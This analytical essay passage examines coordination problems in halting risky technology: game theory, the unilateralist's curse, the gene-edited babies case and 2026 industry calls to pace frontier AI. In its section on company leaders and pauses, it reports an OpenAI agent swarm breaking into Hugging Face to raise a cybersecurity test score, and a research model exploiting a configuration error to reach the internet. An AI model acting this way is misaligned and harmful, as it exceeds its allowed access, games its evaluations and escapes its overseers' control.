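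The same evidence weighs more heavily against the hope that the Soviet Union would have matched American restraint. An essay in The New York Review of Books found no sign that Stalin and his scientists hesitated before starting work on the bomb. Holloway doubts that American restraint would have changed Stalin's policy, according to the bookseller Amok Dispatch. This is strong evidence against what Oppenheimer told Alvarez, but not against York's view, since York had already assumed that the Soviets would go ahead.

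York's military argument therefore holds, provided that the United States would have detected the 1953 test and reacted quickly. It did detect the test, and its response to the first Soviet atomic bomb suggests that it would have reacted quickly. Dean's worry about the allies is harder to dismiss, because a Soviet lead of even a few months might have alarmed them, however many bombs each side had. Unlike Truman, York also knew how long the Soviet programme took.

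The benefit of waiting was uncertain too. York thought a delay might have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, both of whom were more interested in arms control than their predecessors. He put the chance that they would have prevented or limited such bombs at much less than even, but thought the possible benefit was large enough to justify a small risk.

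## When rivals can go ahead: genome editing and the 2026 calls to slow AI

When American officials decided in 1950 to develop a hydrogen bomb, they had one rival to worry about. Scientists who want nobody to edit human embryos, and AI staff who want their industry to slow down, have to worry about many laboratories and companies. One might go ahead because it would like to stop but doubts that the others will, and another because it thinks everyone else is wrong about the danger.

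### Two ways for a halt to fail

Economists call the first situation an assurance problem. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to halt a risky project. This table shows, with invented numbers, how each company values the possible outcomes.

| | Rival waits | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 4 | 0 |
| Company goes ahead | 3 | 2 |

Each company does best if both wait and worst if it waits alone, so it has to guess what its rival will do. If the chance that the rival waits is q, waiting is worth 4q on average and going ahead is worth 3q + 2(1 − q). Waiting is better only if q is above two-thirds, so two companies that both want a halt may still go ahead because neither is confident enough that the other will wait.

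Now suppose that going ahead alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because whoever does it captures the market. Each company then gains by going ahead whatever its rival does, although both would still prefer a joint halt to a race. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Letting each company see that the other has stopped may be enough to solve an assurance problem, but here somebody also has to penalise any company that goes ahead.

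Neither remedy addresses honest disagreement. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider groups that share the same goals but must each estimate whether a project would do more good than harm. Their estimates will err in both directions, so if any group can carry out the project alone, the most optimistic one in effect decides for everybody.

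If each of n groups independently goes ahead with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 5%, that is about 23% for 5 groups and 43% for 11. To reduce the overall risk for 11 groups to 5%, each group's chance of going ahead would have to be below about 0.5%. This can happen even if no group is reckless, since each makes the right decision 95% of the time.

Real groups are not independent, so the formula is a poor forecast. Scientists who read the same papers and talk to one another tend to make the same mistakes, and if all 11 groups always decided alike, the risk would be 5%. If the restraint of some groups makes going first more attractive to the rest, the risk could instead exceed 43% and approach 55%, which is 11 times 5%. The formula also leaves out what happens after the first group acts, when the others may change their minds.

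Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that a group in this position should give weight to others' decisions not to act when they could have. It could also agree to be bound by a vote. If the 11 groups went ahead only when a majority approved, and their errors were independent, a harmful project would get through about once in 170,000 times. Shared errors would make this much more common. In 2019, students faced a similar choice over their copies of GPT-2. One talked to other researchers and kept his copy private, while another two published theirs.

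### The halt on gene-edited babies

By 2015 the CRISPR technique had made it cheap to change a chosen stretch of DNA in a living cell. A baby born from an edited embryo can later pass the change on to their own children, so scientists call this heritable genome editing. Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had helped organise the Asilomar conference, met other scientists in January 2015 to discuss it, and the group urged colleagues not to try it yet. That April a Chinese team reported editing human embryos that could not have developed into babies.

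In December 2015 the US national academies, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Britain's Royal Society held an international summit in Washington, chaired by David Baltimore. The organising committee wanted laboratory research to continue, but said it would be "irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use" of heritable editing until scientists had resolved questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use.

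The committee could not enforce this and did not say who would decide when either condition had been met. A scientist could try to prove that a procedure was safe, but nobody could say what would count as a broad consensus or which society would have to reach it. In 2017 a panel of the US academies concluded that clinical trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases, under strict oversight and where couples had no reasonable alternative. Many people thought this softened the earlier position.

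### He Jiankui

In November 2018, just before a second summit, held in Hong Kong, news broke that twin girls had been born in China from edited embryos. He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling CCR5, a gene that most strains of the virus need to infect cells. The girls' father had HIV, but fertility clinics already had a safe way to stop a father from passing it on. The edits did not match the natural mutation He was trying to imitate, and one twin still had a working copy of the gene. A third child from an edited embryo was born to another couple in 2019.

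He Jiankui's case partly fits the unilateralist's curse. Many scientists could have done the same work but judged it wrong, while he maintained that he was helping families. But he also wanted to be first, and he hid the work. Chinese investigators found that he had forged an ethics approval and that other people had given blood in place of the HIV-positive fathers, whom Chinese rules barred from fertility treatment. He would have had less reason for this deception if he had only misjudged the risks.

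Jon Cohen reported in *Science* in 2019 that a circle of people had known at least part of He Jiankui's plan. Matthew Porteus of Stanford University and Mark DeWitt of the University of California, Berkeley, told He that he should not do it. Stephen Quake, who had supervised him at Stanford, knew of his plans and later of the pregnancy. Craig Mello, a Nobel prize-winning biologist, learned of the pregnancy in April 2018, objected, and asked not to be kept informed. Michael Deem of Rice University, He's doctoral supervisor, told the Associated Press that he had been present when couples gave their consent, though his lawyers later denied that he had taken part in research on people.

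Stanford investigated its own researchers and cleared them. They and the others who disapproved had mostly assumed that their objections would count or that a Chinese ethics board was in charge. Scientists are also used to keeping a colleague's unpublished work confidential, and there was nobody obvious to tell. In 1980, rumours about Martin Cline's unauthorised gene therapy reached the National Institutes of Health, which paid for his research and could punish him. The summit had given no one a similar role. Baltimore told the Hong Kong meeting that there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community" and blamed a lack of transparency. But several scientists did know, so the failure was at least as much in how little they could do with the information.

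The Chinese authorities punished He much more severely than American officials had punished Cline. His university dismissed him in January 2019, and that December a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. He left prison in 2022. The court had to rely on rules about medical practice because China had no criminal law against implanting an edited embryo until March 2021.

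### Has the norm held since?

In June 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said he also wanted to implant edited embryos. Russia's health ministry called clinical use premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead. In March, Berg and 17 others had proposed in *Nature* that governments commit to a moratorium of perhaps five years, after which each could decide for itself. Governments did not adopt a common moratorium, but many already had their own laws. In a survey published in 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing and that none explicitly allowed it. In the United States, Congress has used spending bills since late 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering a trial.

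Nobody publicly reported another gene-edited baby between the third birth in 2019 and the start of 2026. The norm therefore held after its one known breach, but few people had a strong reason to break it again. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Editing could still damage an embryo's DNA in unexpected ways, and He Jiankui's prison sentence was a clear warning.

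The pressure is increasing. In 2025 at least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced that they would research heritable editing with private money, so grant conditions do not apply to them. Preventive said it would not attempt a pregnancy unless it could show that the technique was safe. In May of that year, three organisations representing cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

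He's experiment also put little pressure on others to copy him, because it did not make other clinics' treatments less attractive or give China an advantage that other countries had to match. If the children had been visibly healthier, or if he had made a fortune, the norm might have collapsed. By contrast, a company that goes ahead with a more capable AI model can take its rivals' customers within weeks.

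### What the AI staff asked for

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that 1,386 people eventually signed. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support international work on technical tools and institutions for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for a halt or an immediate slowdown.

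The signatories presented the difficulty as an assurance problem. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that nobody was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Common knowledge means everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. This can matter a good deal in an assurance problem, because a company that privately favours a slowdown gains confidence when it learns that its rivals favour one too. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing mechanisms for coordination without waiting for the government.

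The signatories acted as individuals, not as a panel that a company had asked to review the evidence and recommend a course of action. Many were powerful insiders, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They could have slowed some of the work themselves, so their appeal to the government was either evidence of how strong the competition was or a way of passing on the responsibility.

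The request was also vague about what the tools would do. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a country may build AI above a specified level of capability. The economics blog Noahpinion pointed out that the signatories had assumed that companies were close to automating AI research, that this would be seriously dangerous, and that an option to slow down was a good response. Somebody could accept the first two assumptions and still doubt the third. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the AI company Safe Superintelligence, signed but warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

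### The company leaders join in

The danger became less theoretical that summer, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons, the Hugging Face attack and the accelerating use of AI to build better AI. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. Berkowitz (2026) recorded the responses in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, whose company had not joined earlier calls, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Altman agreed early that afternoon,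 and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed in the evening.

The proposal they agreed to was fairly modest. Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, roughly the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.

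The evaluators address the assurance problem. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic, in a separate warning about self-improving AI, had argued that a pause would need the leading developers to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed. Evaluators with badges and laptops inside each company could provide some of that evidence. By November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators. But an evaluator who checks safety practices doesn't necessarily tell a rival how fast the company is moving, and the company may consider that information a trade secret.

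Companies that agree to limit their output may also break competition law. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" without government support. Altman answered that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Both were right, because a company can always slow down on its own but may not be allowed to agree with competitors to do so.

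Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, calls the companies' position "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", as Axios did. But he describes neither company wanting to slow down without some assurance about the other, which is closer to an assurance problem. It is hard to tell which account is correct. The leaders' statements suggest that they would prefer a joint slowdown to winning the race, but Martin notes that investors push the other way, and AI stocks fell after the leaders spoke. If a company would still gain by racing after its rivals had slowed, evaluators would only reveal that it had defected, and it would take a law to make defecting unprofitable.

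### Three pauses in 2026

The companies also stopped some work on their own.

| Company | What it stopped | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | Parts of its model development | Two weeks | Further safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Tighter security and no internet access |
| Anthropic, announced in November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Anthropic's satisfaction with its own progress |

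OpenAI had agreed to the first pause in advance. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had rated an unreleased model called Astra a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and that its safety framework committed it to pausing development at that level. It was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety. OpenAI kept the commitment, but it had also written the rule, measured the risk and decided when it had done enough. It released GPT-6 Astra a few weeks later.

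The second pause began around 20 September, about a week after Altman endorsed pacing, but had a more specific cause. One of OpenAI's research models had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This was a response to an accident, much like closing a laboratory after a leak, and so is weak evidence that the company was willing to give up speed. (OpenAI's decision later that month to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra was separate and concerned a release.)

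OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training, but it had done so on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). A rival that was holding back because it believed OpenAI's training had stopped would have been mistaken for three weeks. OpenAI had made no promise to its competitors, but a joint pause will last only if participants learn within hours or days that one of them has restarted. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point to Fortune (2026) in early September, when he asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

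### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay is the best test of whether a company will slow down without being forced to by an accident. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy to steal the model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

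Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Shareholders could also now punish the delay, because Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut 11 days earlier (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

The effect on AI development as a whole looks much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reported a median estimate, from the AI Futures Project's model, of 2 to 3 days' delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities. That is roughly one day gained for every two or three weeks of waiting. Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate. The delay is probably so short mainly because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff could keep finding better methods with the models they already had,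 and use those methods when pretraining began.

The two assessments are compatible, because a company can lose an important commercial lead in six weeks even if the world gets dangerous AI almost as soon as it would have without the delay. The delay shouldn't count as much of a slowdown, but it may still be worthwhile, since Anthropic's stated aim was to train this model more safely and guard it better, which the forecast does not measure.

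Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimated that if this continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, considerably more than the postponed training run would. Amodei wanted a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, at least at first. Lifland estimated that starting this in January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates depend on a model with wide uncertainty, but comparing them is useful because waits after each new model add up, unlike a single delay.

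Some critics wanted a much greater slowdown. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had understood Amodei to be proposing to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), after reading about the 14 days, he changed the figure to 85. He supposed for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separated today's AI from the most dangerous kind, in which case the waits would total only 12 weeks.

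### China, capture and lost cures

The most common objection to any slowdown is that China would catch up. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody there was having a similar change of heart. Amodei accepted part of the objection. He argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead, or projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. In November he estimated that this lead was rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and he wanted to protect it by restricting exports to China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that there was room for reasonable precautions.

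The strength of the objection depends on how long a slowdown has to last. The measures the companies have taken or proposed would delay the automation of AI research by between a few days and two months. If Amodei's figure is right, that is well within the American lead and would not put China ahead. But Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead, so he considers an agreement with China essential. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume slowly if negotiations fail. His plan resembles what Fermi and Rabi proposed for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and it carries the same risk that the other side will keep working during the pause.

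An agreement would also be hard to check. Another analysis published by the Council on Foreign Relations expresses doubt that the race can slow, because Anthropic itself says a meaningful pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree. Amodei compared a limit on the speed of self-improvement to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. Inspectors can count missiles, but nobody has yet agreed on a way to measure how fast a laboratory's AI is improving itself. The two governments have taken a smaller step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

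David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election stunt. His challenge was useful because it could be tested. Anthropic met it in part with its evaluators, its six-week delay and its 14-day wait, none of which bound any competitor. But these steps were a small burden compared with what a law might impose on a smaller company. Rich companies can sincerely want safety rules and also prefer rules that they will find easier to follow than their rivals will.

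A pause would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a long pause would lead to many avoidable deaths. He replies that spending another year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the chance of a disaster, and that progress would still be fast. That delay is reasonable if it does reduce the danger. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them.

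### The comparison with Asilomar

In October 2026 reporters began asking whether AI companies could learn from the biologists of the 1970s. Fountain raised the question in a radio report, and KASU's *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026) addressed it the next day.

In both cases, the people asking for restraint were leaders in their field and would have to give up some of their own work. Both groups also had reason to fear harsher rules if they did nothing. Berkowitz thought that publicly putting safety first might be the AI industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others, and Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to force a pause.

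The AI companies have an easier task in one respect, because there are fewer of them. The 1974 letter depended on the cooperation of every molecular biology laboratory, while four companies made up most of the American frontier in September 2026. If each of four groups had the same 5% chance of going ahead, at least one would do so about 19% of the time. It is also much easier to put evaluators in four companies than in hundreds of laboratories.

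But the biologists gave up far less. They put off only two kinds of experiment for seven months, while AI companies would have to hold back the product that investors had just paid billions for. Most of the biologists also depended on one public funder, which could make their agreement a condition of its grants. The AI companies pay for their own research, and the government that could bind them was reluctant to, because it feared losing its lead over China.

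The biologists also knew roughly what would let them resume. They could match the containment to the risk and, where necessary, wait for a weakened strain of bacteria. In January Anthropic will have to decide whether its next model is safe enough to train, but it has not published a test that the model or its security must pass. The companies' leaders have endorsed pacing but have not agreed on how slow is slow enough.

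Heritable genome editing is a closer match on this last point. The 2015 summit also set conditions without making anyone responsible for judging whether they had been met, and one scientist went ahead based on his own view of them. The halt recovered because other scientists had no need to follow him. A halt among AI companies would be unlikely to recover this way, because if one company broke it, each of the others would have to decide within weeks whether to keep waiting while a competitor sold a better product.
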